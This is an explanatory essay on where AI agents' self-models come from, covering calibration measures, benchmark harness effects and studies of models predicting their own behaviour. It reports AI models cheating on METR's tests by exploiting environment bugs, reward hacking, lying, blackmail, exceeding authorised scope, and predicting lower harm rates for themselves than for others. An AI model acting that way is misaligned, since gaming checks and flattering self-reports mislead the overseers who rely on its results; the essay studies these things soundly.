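# Where an AI agent's self-model comes from: written descriptions and the record of its own behaviour

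## What a self-model is and how its accuracy is measured

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. The software gives the model a task, then runs the commands the model writes and returns the results until the task ends. Before a task, users often ask an agent what it can do and how it will behave. An agent's self-model is whatever lets it predict its own behaviour or success, and we test it by checking whether those predictions come true.

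Suppose a company offers a coding agent a contract to repair a concurrency bug, which appears only when two processes run at once. A successful repair earns one dollar and a failed one costs one dollar. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models coding contracts on these terms in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. The agent can expect to gain by accepting only if its chance of success exceeds one half. Its role description, a few lines of text that the developer places before every task, calls it an "expert software engineer". The model's documentation lists a score of 60 per cent on a public benchmark of coding problems. The agent also has a log of its earlier work for the company, including ten attempts at concurrency bugs, eight of which ended in failing tests. The description and the score favour accepting the contract, but the log favours declining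 it.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model (prompts, tools, memory, retry rules). Any measure of an agent's ability reflects the model and scaffold together, so a benchmark score earned under one scaffold may not hold under another. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations, reasoning steps, actions and results in one attempt at a task. A behavioural record is a collection of trajectories with their measured outcomes. The outcomes are needed because a log without test results shows what the agent did but not whether it worked.

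The word "self-model" does not imply consciousness. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) uses the term in the same behavioural sense. A model succeeds in the paper's tests when its answers about itself match what it does, whether those answers come from some access to its own workings, cues in the prompt, or general knowledge of how language models behave.

A self-model can predict an agent's capability (how often it succeeds at a kind of task when it tries) or its disposition (how often it acts in a certain way in a kind of situation). *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measures both with the same exam questions. Capability is the share of questions in a subject that a model answers correctly, and disposition is the share of those correct answers that it abandons when a user insists on a different option. A model can predict whether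 it will give in by foreseeing only its own response, but to predict whether it will be right, it also needs some knowledge of the right answer. Blandfort and Pawar warn that self-prediction of capability mixes these two kinds of knowledge. The coding contract is a question about capability, so the agent can get it wrong because it doesn't know about the bug as easily as because it doesn't know enough about itself.

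### What "more than a prior" could mean

A prior is an expectation held before seeing some evidence, and a posterior is the expectation afterwards. An identity prior is what an agent expects of itself from descriptions alone, before counting any evidence from its own behaviour. For a kind of task the agent has never tried, it has only this prior. In the example, the estimate is 60 per cent from the benchmark score and 20 per cent from the log of concurrency bugs. A sensible estimate lies between the two, with weights given by Bayes' rule, and moves towards the log's figure as the log grows. If the benchmark gets as much weight as ten of the agent's own attempts, the estimate is 40 per cent and the agent should decline.

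A description might supply more than this if it contains evidence specific to the agent. A developer can write "expert software engineer" in any model's description, whereas "repaired two of ten concurrency bugs for this company" may be true of only one agent. But the second statement summarises the behavioural record, so it is only as reliable as that record.

A description might also become true because the agent reads it. An agent whose prompt contains "always ask before deleting files" may ask more often because of that line. This effect is plausible for dispositions but less so for capabilities, since a line in a prompt can at most bring out a skill the model already has.

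On the most ambitious reading, a self-model is knowledge that needs no checking, and the agent would be the final authority on itself. A written description alone can't give it that authority, because the same words can be true in one case and false in another. The agent would need privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same record lacks.

### Ten tasks and three forecasts

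Different measures of accuracy can give very different results for the same agent. In an invented example, an agent attempts ten tasks, two each of five kinds, and completes six. The table gives three forecasts it might have made beforehand, as percentage chances of success. The flat forecast uses the benchmark score for every task. The high forecast gives every completed task a higher chance than every failed one, but all its chances are high. The by-kind forecast uses one number for each kind of task.

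| Kind of task | Outcomes | Flat | High | By kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | success, success | 60, 60 | 95, 95 | 90, 90 |
| Refactoring | success, success | 60, 60 | 95, 95 | 80, 80 |
| Ordinary bug | success, failure | 60, 60 | 95, 85 | 80, 80 |
| Dependency upgrade | success, failure | 60, 60 | 95, 85 | 40, 40 |
| Concurrency bug | failure, failure | 60, 60 | 85, 85 | 40, 40 |

Barkan and colleagues define overconfidence as the mean predicted success rate minus the actual one. The high forecast averages 91 per cent and the actual rate is 60 per cent, so the overconfidence is 31 points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap for some real agents, which predict 77 per cent success and achieve 22 per cent, a difference of 55 points. For dispositions, the same subtraction is called signed bias.

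Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated forecast, tasks given an 80 per cent chance of success succeed about 80 per cent of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, we group forecasts into bins by stated probability, find the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. In the by-kind forecast, both tasks at 90 per cent succeed (a gap of 10 points), three of the four at 80 per cent succeed (a gap of 5), and one of the four at 40 per cent succeeds (a gap of 15). The weighted average is 10 points.

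Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. Its standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher forecast. The definition in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives ties half credit, so a forecast that gives every task the same probability scores 0.5. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The by-kind forecast scores 3.5 points on the six pairs that include the failed ordinary bug and 5.5 on the six pairs for each of the other three failures, for a total of 20 out of 24, or 0.83.

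Skill is the improvement over a predictor that uses only the base rate. Zeng and colleagues show why this comparison is needed with a model whose answer changes in response to 5 per cent of edits to its prompt. The model would score 0.95 by always predicting "no change", even if it could not tell which edits change its answer. For stated probabilities, the natural starting point is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. A predictor that gives all ten tasks the base rate of 60 per cent has a Brier score of 0.24. The by-kind forecast has a score of 0.162, so its skill is 0.24 minus 0.162, or about 0.08.

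Correlation across conditions compares predicted rates with measured rates over a set of situations, which here are kinds of task. The measured rates, from top to bottom, are 100, 100, 50, 50 and 0 per cent, and the by-kind forecast correlates with them at 0.79 (Pearson's r, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation). A constant forecast, such as a model's prediction that it would give in to pushback 0 per cent of the time in every subject, has no defined correlation, and Blandfort and Pawar score it as zero.

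| Measure | Flat | High | By kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (points) | 0 | 31 | 6 |
| Expected calibration error (points) | 0 | 37 | 10 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Skill over the base rate | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| Correlation across kinds | undefined | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Earnings, accepting above 50 per cent | $2 | $2 | $4 |

The flat forecast has exactly the right average and no discrimination. The high forecast has perfect discrimination, yet it scores lower on skill than always predicting the average. Both lead the agent to accept all ten contracts and earn two dollars. With the high forecast, someone who held the behavioural record could notice that only forecasts above 90 come true, accept only those contracts, and earn six dollars. No threshold would increase the earnings from the flat forecast. An error of level is therefore much easier to correct from outside than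 a lack of discrimination.

Discrimination can come from ranking tasks by difficulty or from telling successful attempts at a task from failed ones. The by-kind forecast assigns the same number to both ordinary bugs, though the agent repaired only one of them, so all of its 0.83 comes from ranking kinds of task by difficulty. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measures the two abilities separately, computing one AUROC between tasks, from each task's average confidence, and another within tasks, from successful and failed attempts at the same task. An agent could score well between tasks and still report equal confidence in an attempt that is working and one that has gone wrong.

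### When a correct answer is not self-knowledge

An agent's self-report, its answer to a question about its own behaviour or ability, can be correct without revealing anything specific to that agent. A driver who says that he brakes more slowly in the rain is right, but he would be right about any driver. Similarly, if most capable models fail at concurrency bugs, an agent that predicts its own failure there may be repeating something it learned about AI systems in general. This hardly matters for the decision about the contract, since a correct generic forecast saves the same dollar, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how this agent differs from others.

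Blandfort and Pawar, who tested self-reports on nine behavioural evaluations, use a generic-subject control to check whether an agent's accurate self-reports reflect knowledge of itself. They ask the same question with the same information, but about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If the generic answers predict the agent's behaviour equally well, the accuracy of its self-reports is not evidence that it knows itself.

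Their cross-model mean predicts the agent's behaviour by averaging the measured behaviour of other models, without consulting the agent at all. Suppose other agents succeed at the five kinds of task in the example 90, 80, 60, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. Those figures correlate with this agent's results at 0.98, compared with 0.79 for its own by-kind forecast. A self-report can contain self-knowledge without beating the cross-model mean, because an agent could know its few peculiarities and be vague about everything it shares with other models. A better test is whether the self-report improves a prediction that already includes the mean. Even if it does, the improvement could come from generic knowledge that this particular set of models happens not to reflect.

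How much a low correlation means depends on how high it could have gone. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach, given that measured rates come from a limited number of attempts. Suppose this agent's true success rates are the same 90, 80, 60, 50 and 20 per cent. If the agent tries a kind of task with a true rate of 50 per cent only twice, its measured rate will be 0 or 100 per cent half of the time, so even a forecaster who knew the true rates would often look wrong. The true rates have a variance of 0.075, and chance adds 0.09 on average. The real share of the variation is 0.075 / 0.165, or about 0.45, and the ceiling is roughly the square root of that, 0.67. Both correlations in the previous paragraph exceed this ceiling, which can happen by chance with so few attempts. Twenty attempts at each kind would raise the ceiling to about 0.94. Blandfort and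 Pawar estimate their ceilings by simulating repeated measurements, and they discard any case in which less than half of the variation is real. On these assumptions, they would discard the example above, because ten tasks illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to judge an agent.

### Two precedents from psychology

The idea that a self-model might come from a record of one's own behaviour predates language models. In *Self-Perception* (1967), the social psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people often infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an observer would, at least when they have no settled attitude and their inner feelings are ambiguous. He reworked a known experiment in which people paid $1 to praise a dull task came to like it more than people paid $20. Bem's subjects only heard a recording of the praise and learned the payment, but they also concluded that the $1 speaker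 had enjoyed the task more. Observers could therefore reach the same answer from outside evidence, though this doesn't prove that the speakers reached it that way. Later experiments favoured a rival explanation, discomfort at contradicting oneself, in cases where people argued for positions they clearly rejected.

Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, named four sources of people's expectations that they can do something: their own performance, watching others perform, verbal persuasion, and bodily arousal. He considered performance especially influential. He argued that persuasion produces weaker expectations, which bad experiences easily undo, because it lacks "an authentic experiential base". His evidence came largely from treatments for phobias, where performing the feared act worked better than imagining it. He was explaining the strength of expectations and their effect on behaviour,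 not their accuracy. He still thought that people who are told they are capable and also get practical help are likely to try harder than people who get only the help. But if conditions don't make success possible, he expected encouragement to lead to failures that discredit whoever gave it.

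## What role descriptions, capability claims and evaluation results tell an agent about itself

The coding agent in the example has two pieces of text about itself, the line "expert software engineer" and a benchmark score of 60 per cent. Its developer might add a sentence from a launch announcement that calls the underlying model the best yet at programming. How far each text should move the agent's estimate depends on what its author had observed before writing it. (Such text can also change how an agent behaves, but that is a separate matter from its value as evidence.)

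### Role descriptions

A role description sets out what an agent is for. An agent described as an "expert software engineer" can infer that it will mostly see programming tasks. The description may also list its tools and the files it may edit. These facts can help the agent predict its success, since an agent that can't run tests should expect to miss more bugs, but they aren't evidence of how well it does the job.

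The word "expert" in a prompt is evidence of ability only if developers write it more often about able agents than about weak ones. Suppose 95 per cent of developers whose agents are good at handling concurrency bugs would write it, and so would 90 per cent of those whose agents are bad at it. An agent that initially gave itself a 50 per cent chance of being good would then raise that to about 51 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the real ones are likely to be close together too, because a company that replaced its model with a much weaker one would probably leave the word in the prompt.

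### Capability claims

A capability claim is someone's forecast of what a model can do. It deserves more weight than a role description because its author usually had some evidence, but that evidence often concerns an earlier model or AI systems in general. This is partly because developers collect most of a model's training text before anyone can test the finished model, so what the model learns about AI systems from that text mainly describes its predecessors.

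Claims about what AI systems can do can go out of date quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games and reported that the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent as of March 2026. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 per cent under one set-up and 99.9 per cent under another. An agent running on Astra that knew only the earlier figure would have predicted almost certain failure. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation itself had expected AI systems to need more actions than people even in games they solved, but in the higher-scoring set-up Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

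Even when a claim is about the right model, it can go further than its evidence. OpenAI calls Astra "our most aligned model" and tells users that they can delegate tasks with greater confidence in its judgement. One of the tests it cites measures whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Astra did so in 0 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. An agent running on Astra could reasonably expect a low rate in similar situations, but predicting that its judgement will be good in general goes well beyond what this test measured.

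Independent evaluators also extrapolate from one model to another. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, found that small improvements on models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain serious risks. It later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be such an improvement, with no risk-critical changes to its architecture or training incentives. Because METR stated these conditions, readers can check whether they still hold for the next model.

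### From trajectories to a published score

An evaluation result summarises real attempts, so it deserves more weight than a forecast about the same model. To produce a result, evaluators choose a model and its settings, put the model in a scaffold, and run it on a set of tasks. They score each trajectory by a rule, combine the scores, and publish one or a few figures, which other people then quote. Each step loses information that an agent would need to predict its own success.

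In ARC-AGI-3, an agent sees a grid of coloured cells and presses a key or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells it the goal, so it has to work out the rules and the winning condition over a series of levels. The score compares the number of actions it takes with a human baseline, the median count among people who completed the level. Reasoning steps, tool calls and internal retries don't count as actions, so two agents can get the same score even if one reasons for far longer before each move. The score is also averaged over levels and games, so it doesn't show which games the agent failed.

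The foundation tested Astra under two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every provider, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The foundation also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

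| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures are the best scores in their columns. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points under the Standard harness but only about 3 under the other. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so we can't tell from the table how much of that reversal is chance.

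Which figure is the better guide for an agent running on Astra depends on how its scaffold handles memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history got too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised the history instead, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from the higher number. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that a standard set-up keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because a common harness is better for ranking models but a realistic one better predicts how a particular agent will do.

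People can also leave out the harness when they quote a score. OpenAI's sentence announcing that Astra had saturated the benchmark at 99.9 per cent did not name one. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people then compared this figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

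### Three scores from the same attempts

Scoring rules can matter as much as scaffolds. METR summarises an agent's ability at software tasks as a 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the agent completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve of success probability against human task time.

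A time horizon at a single success rate doesn't show how an agent's chance of success changes with task length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success but only about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. If an agent earns one dollar for completing a coding contract and loses one for failing, it needs a 50 per cent chance of success to break even. If it loses four dollars for failing, it needs an 80 per cent chance, and relying on the 12-hour figure would lead it to accept contracts that are far too long.

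In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. Its standard method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

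All three figures come from the same attempts, but they measure different things. The lowest figure estimates how well the agent completes tasks within the rules. It mixes capability with disposition, since an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The highest figure estimates how well the agent gets results that pass the check, whether or not it cheats. The middle figure discards the cheating attempts, which left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

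METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It also believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate may differ under another scaffold. METR still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so in effect a capability claim replaced the evaluation result. METR's public tracker had no firmer figure when Metavert read it on 6 October 2026, because its last logged update was from 8 May, before the Sol evaluation.

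### What makes an evaluation match the agent

Grounding a self-model means tying it to measured behaviour, so that it changes when the behaviour changes. An evaluation of the agent itself measures behaviour, but it grounds the self-model only to the extent that its conditions match those of the agent's work. For example, if a company tests its agent on twenty of the company's own concurrency bugs, in the usual scaffold, and counts a bug as repaired when the company's tests pass, the result is as good as any other behavioural record.

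For a published score to serve the same purpose, the evaluators must have tested the same version of the model at the same reasoning effort. The scaffold must have had the same memory, tools, prompt, retries and limits on time or cost. The scoring rule must match what the user counts as success, including how it treats forbidden shortcuts. The evaluators must also have run enough attempts that chance has little effect on the score.

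For an evaluation result to tell an agent how well it will do its own work, the test tasks must be of the same kinds as its actual tasks, in similar proportions, and about as unfamiliar to it. The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1 per cent in a known game environment and 0 per cent in an unfamiliar one. Training can also make a benchmark familiar. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers trained leading models, perhaps unintentionally, on many tasks like those in its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which correctly used the benchmark's numerical colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it.

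A score can still be useful despite some mismatches. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and new testing software, every figure changed somewhat, but the new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals. This is only mildly reassuring, because such intervals are wide. The current one for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

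A description that matches an agent's behaviour can also become outdated. If the company gives its agent a new memory system, the agent's success rate may change the same day, while the documented score stays at 60 per cent until someone repeats the test. A self-model that relies on that score was grounded when the evaluators ran the test, but it no longer changes with the agent's behaviour.

### Different histories behind the same profile

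Even a well-matched score is a summary that many different histories can produce. In the ten-task example from the previous section, an agent could complete any of 210 different combinations of six tasks and score 60 per cent. From the score alone, it can't tell whether it fails at concurrency bugs.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Situated Identity Test*, prove a general version of this point. Suppose *m* agents with the same profile but different histories answer the same question, and no answer is valid for more than one history. If an agent's only information about itself is the profile, its chance of giving any particular answer is the same whichever history is its own. The chances of giving an answer valid for the first history, the second and so on therefore add up to at most 1, so the agents' average chance of giving a valid answer is at most 1/*m*.

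For example, two copies of the coding agent might work for different companies with the same role description and benchmark score. One has repaired two of the ten concurrency bugs it tried, and the other has repaired eight of ten. A manager asks each whether it has repaired most of the concurrency bugs it tried. If the profile leads both to say yes 70 per cent of the time, the first is right 30 per cent of the time and the second 70 per cent, for an average of 50 per cent. The average would be the same however often they said yes. If each instead gave itself a 50 per cent chance of repairing the next such bug, the forecast would have the same weakness as the flat one in the ten-task example, because it would be identical for the agent that should accept the contract and the one that should decline.

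The limit applies only to what the profile leaves out. If the profile included the repair counts, the agent could answer the manager's question, but the profile would then contain part of the record. The limit also doesn't apply if anything else in the prompt, even a name, differs between the agents in a way that reveals the answer.

He and Yu test the argument with invented life histories. In their illustration, two characters called Mara are 30-year-old software engineers from Montana with the same education, hobbies and personality. One built robots in Seattle and never visited Asia, while the other worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. If a user asks where Mara found the best matcha in Kyoto, an agent that knows only this shared profile may describe a tea shop, which would be a false memory for the first Mara. To pass the test, an agent must recall events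 from its own history and reject events that aren't in it.

The design compares nine configurations of the same model. These include giving it no identity information, the profile alone, the full history, search over that history, structured summaries of it, or exactly the relevant evidence. One program extracts the claims from each answer without seeing which are correct, and another checks them against the history by fixed rules. He and Yu plan 25 pairs of histories and about 10,000 questions, but so far they have run only a pilot on two pairs, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Agents with only the profile never gave an answer that fitted the right history and not its twin, while agents with information from the history did so 87.5 to 100 per cent of the time. The profile-only rate can fall below 50 per cent because an answer may fit neither history, for example if the agent declines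 to answer.

Two pairs are too few to estimate how large the difference is in general, but the upper limit comes from the proof, not the pilot. A more important limitation for self-models is that the histories are also written descriptions. The pilot suggests that agents can use a detailed record to answer questions about its contents, but it can't show that such a record predicts performance, because Mara never did any of the things in it.

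### Reciting a profile

An agent may have a profile and still leave most of it out when it describes itself. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) gave agents a profile in a file that they loaded at the start of every conversation. It contained a name (their "designation"), a predecessor or "parent", a form of address for a human collaborator, a mission, values and working habits. The study paired each of 16 invented profiles with three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) and gave each of the 48 combinations 32 test prompts.

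When asked for a single fact, the agents correctly gave their designation, their parent or how they addressed their collaborator in all 48 cases for each fact. Another prompt asked them to say in four natural sentences who they were, where they came from, what they were there to do and how they addressed their collaborator. Of the 48 descriptions they wrote, 42 included the form of address, but only 14 included the designation and one included the parent.

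The agents could usually state the missing facts when asked for them. In a follow-up with eight profiles and one model, Zhao and Zhao kept the four-sentence format but asked explicitly for the designation, parent, mission and form of address. The number of self-portraits with the exact labels for all three items they checked (designation, parent and form of address) rose from none to seven. In another follow-up, they replaced the labels for the agent's software in its start-up text. The designation then appeared in seven of eight self-portraits instead of one, but the parent still appeared in none. A free self-description is therefore an unreliable list of what an agent has been told, because small changes in wording affect which facts appear.

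These counts come from one answer per condition and from a single provider's models, and an exact-text search can miss a faithful paraphrase. But they don't depend on a judgement of quality, unlike Zhao and Zhao's measures of whether agents acted on their profiles. In one of those tests, agents had to choose between equally feasible actions according to their stated values and habits. On one set of profiles, an AI judge gave Luna 75.9 per cent for recall and 56.2 for behaviour, while Sol received 77.7 and 79.7. So an agent that recalls its profile fairly well may or may not follow it. The size of the gap between recall and behaviour is uncertain, because a second AI judge gave the same grade to only 48 per cent of the answers and its overall average was 12.5 points lower.

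An agent could recite its profile perfectly, and even follow it, without the profile being true. Zhao and Zhao's designations can't be wrong, because a designation is whatever the file assigns, but the same file could also contain a false claim about ability. If the developer wrote "repairs eight of ten concurrency bugs" into it, the agent could repeat that claim as reliably as its own name, even if the company's log showed eight failures in ten attempts.

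## Whether a model's account of its behaviour is about that model

A manager can also ask the coding agent about its behaviour without giving it a profile to recite. Suppose she asks how often it would drop a correct diagnosis of a bug because a user insisted on a different one, and it answers "never". The answer may be accurate, but almost any AI assistant might have given it. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether such answers are about the particular model by comparing models' predictions with their measured behaviour in nine evaluations.

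Five of the evaluations measure responses to questions: exam accuracy, giving in to pushback, choosing a wrong exam option because it earns more points (reward hacking), demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, and lying under pressure. The other four test the model as an agent. PropensityBench tests whether it uses a forbidden tool as pressure increases, and another tests whether it resorts to blackmail or leaks information when something threatens its goals. The last two score the same airline customer-service conversations, one for forbidden actions and one for hand-offs to a human.

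The study tests six small or mid-sized models and three larger ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It counts each of those three twice, with and without reasoning, which makes twelve entries from six labs. Blandfort and Pawar tried fifteen ways of predicting behaviour. They chose the settings for each method on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored each method once on data they had held back. Of thirteen expected results, nine held, one partly held and three failed.

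### One model under pushback

The paper illustrates its method with Llama-3.3-70B and the pushback evaluation, which measures how often a model gives up correct exam answers in each subject when a user disputes them. To get a self-report, Blandfort and Pawar described this situation to Llama for each subject and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. It answered 0 for every subject. In the paper's example, the answer was also 0 when the question was about a capable AI assistant instead. Blandfort and Pawar then showed Llama the exact test questions one at a time, asked for a prediction on each, and averaged the predictions for each subject. These averages correlated with the measured rates at +0.20, while the cross-model mean, which uses no answers from Llama, correlated at +0.37.

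### Taking the model out of the question

The same pattern appears in the averages over all models and evaluations.

| What the prediction uses | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about the model itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured history, read by the model | +0.19 |
| The model's measured history, read by an outside analyst | +0.28 |
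| Exact test items, asked about the model itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items, other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Giving more information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact items, self-predictions scored 0.03 lower than generic ones in a paired comparison (95 per cent interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher), so any benefit from naming the model is small.

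The original generic question still described the situation to the model as "you", so a model could have imagined itself and reported the result as a fact about AI agents. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the surrounding text in the third person and tested the new version on the six smaller models. Self-predictions then correlated with behaviour at +0.37 and generic predictions at +0.38.

The +0.35 for other models' answers is harder to interpret, because averaging several models' answers removes some of the noise in each. A fairer test is to compare one model's answers at a time with its own behaviour and with other models' behaviour. If Llama's predictions are about Llama in particular, they should match its measured rates better than they match another model's. Across all models, the item-by-item predictions correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and at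 +0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The difference of +0.02 is tiny, and the answers about AI agents in general showed a similar one.

In the history experiments, each model saw its own measured rates for some conditions and predicted the rest. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same history, made better predictions than the model itself. Sonnet 4 might be better at reading such records, so Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the six smaller models read its own history and those of the other five. The predictions correlated with behaviour at +0.24 when a model read its own history and +0.25 when it read another's. This suggests that the coding agent's log of concurrency bugs would be about as useful to a different model as to the agent itself.

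### How much there was to know

These comparisons can reveal self-knowledge only where models behave differently from one another. If every model finds the same exam subjects hard, a description of AI agents in general fits each of them, and self-knowledge would add little. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to a model. They divided the correlation between a model's rates and the cross-model mean by the noise ceiling, which is the correlation a perfect predictor could reach, then squared the result and subtracted it from 1. If the correlation is 0.6 and the noise ceiling is 0.9, the other models account for (0.6 / 0.9)², or 44 per cent, of the variation that isn't noise, and the remaining 56 per cent is specific to the model.

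The estimated share is about 0.04 for exam accuracy and 0.10 for reward hacking, so the lack of a self-advantage on those two evaluations means little. It is 0.62 for PropensityBench, 0.76 for demographic bias, and about 0.97 for forbidden actions by the airline agent. Blandfort and Pawar use these figures only to rank the evaluations, because the values depend on which models are in the pool. Each figure is also an upper limit on what a model could report about itself, since there may be stable quirks that no model can describe.

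I would put more weight on the demographic-bias test than on the airline evaluation, even though the airline evaluation has the largest share. The airline test has only seven conditions, so its correlations are very noisy, and the models saw just the opening of a long conversation. The demographic-bias test has 33 conditions, and the models saw everything that defines each condition. Even with that information, asking about the model itself didn't improve the predictions. The item-by-item predictions correlated with behaviour at +0.26 whether the question was about the model or about AI agents in general.

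The item-by-item self-predictions still added a little information to the cross-model mean, with a partial correlation of +0.12 (95 per cent interval +0.05 to +0.20), mostly because of demographic bias and pushback. That information could be self-knowledge or just generic knowledge that the mean lacks.

A more direct test uses the difference between a model's prediction for itself and its prediction for AI agents in general. A higher prediction for itself, such as 30 per cent against 20, implies that it is more prone to the behaviour than others. If models have self-knowledge, this difference should correlate with the difference between their measured rates and the cross-model mean. In four versions of this test on the smaller models, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and every interval included zero.

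### The favourable bias

Naming the model does change how high its predictions are. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap shrank to 9 points when they saw the exact items. The table shows the mean error (predicted minus actual) for predictions made from a description alone.

| Behaviour | Error about itself (points) | Error about AI agents in general (points) |
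|---|---|---|
| Giving in to pushback | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Forbidden airline actions | −12 | −5 |
| Forbidden tools (PropensityBench) | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaks and similar acts | −33 | −17 |

The generic answers were closer to the truth for five of the six behaviours. The exception was reward hacking, where the models were nearly right about themselves on average and far too pessimistic about AI agents in general. The bias is favourable in that naming the model lowers the predicted rate of harm, whether or not the lower figure is more accurate.

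The shift reversed for exam accuracy, where a high rate is flattering. Models predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves than for AI agents in general, although both predictions were too low. The shift almost disappeared for demographic bias, where the score is a difference between two groups and neither direction is flattering. This suggests that models don't simply give lower numbers whenever a question is about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the claims they fixed in advance.

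The answer "never" gives the manager little reassurance. She could ask what capable agents in general would do, which should rank situations just as accurately and usually give a less flattering estimate of how often the behaviour occurs. Measurements from similar models, if she has them, are likely to be better still.

### Larger models

Self-knowledge did not clearly improve with model capability. On the four evaluations that allow a fair comparison, the correlations for frontier models' self-reports were only 0.02 higher than those for smaller models. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a useful improvement remains possible. Blandfort and Pawar had expected to show that any advantage was below 0.05, and this was one of the three predictions that failed.

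Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam accuracy tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of +0.48), but chance could easily produce a correlation this strong with so few models. The evidence against improvement is somewhat stronger for the item-by-item predictions. Where frontier models did better on these, their generic answers improved too, and their predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted the frontier models' own behaviour.

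### Why the answers might be generic

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, and use it to answer questions about themselves. They argue that nothing in pretraining or preference tuning rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. The self-reports fit this account. On demographic bias, the smaller models' reports correlated with one another at +0.74, but with the reporting model's own behaviour at only +0.35. Their explanation is still an interpretation, because no experiment varied the training text. Labs also tune their models in similar ways, which could produce similar answers even if the models had been trained on different descriptions of AI.

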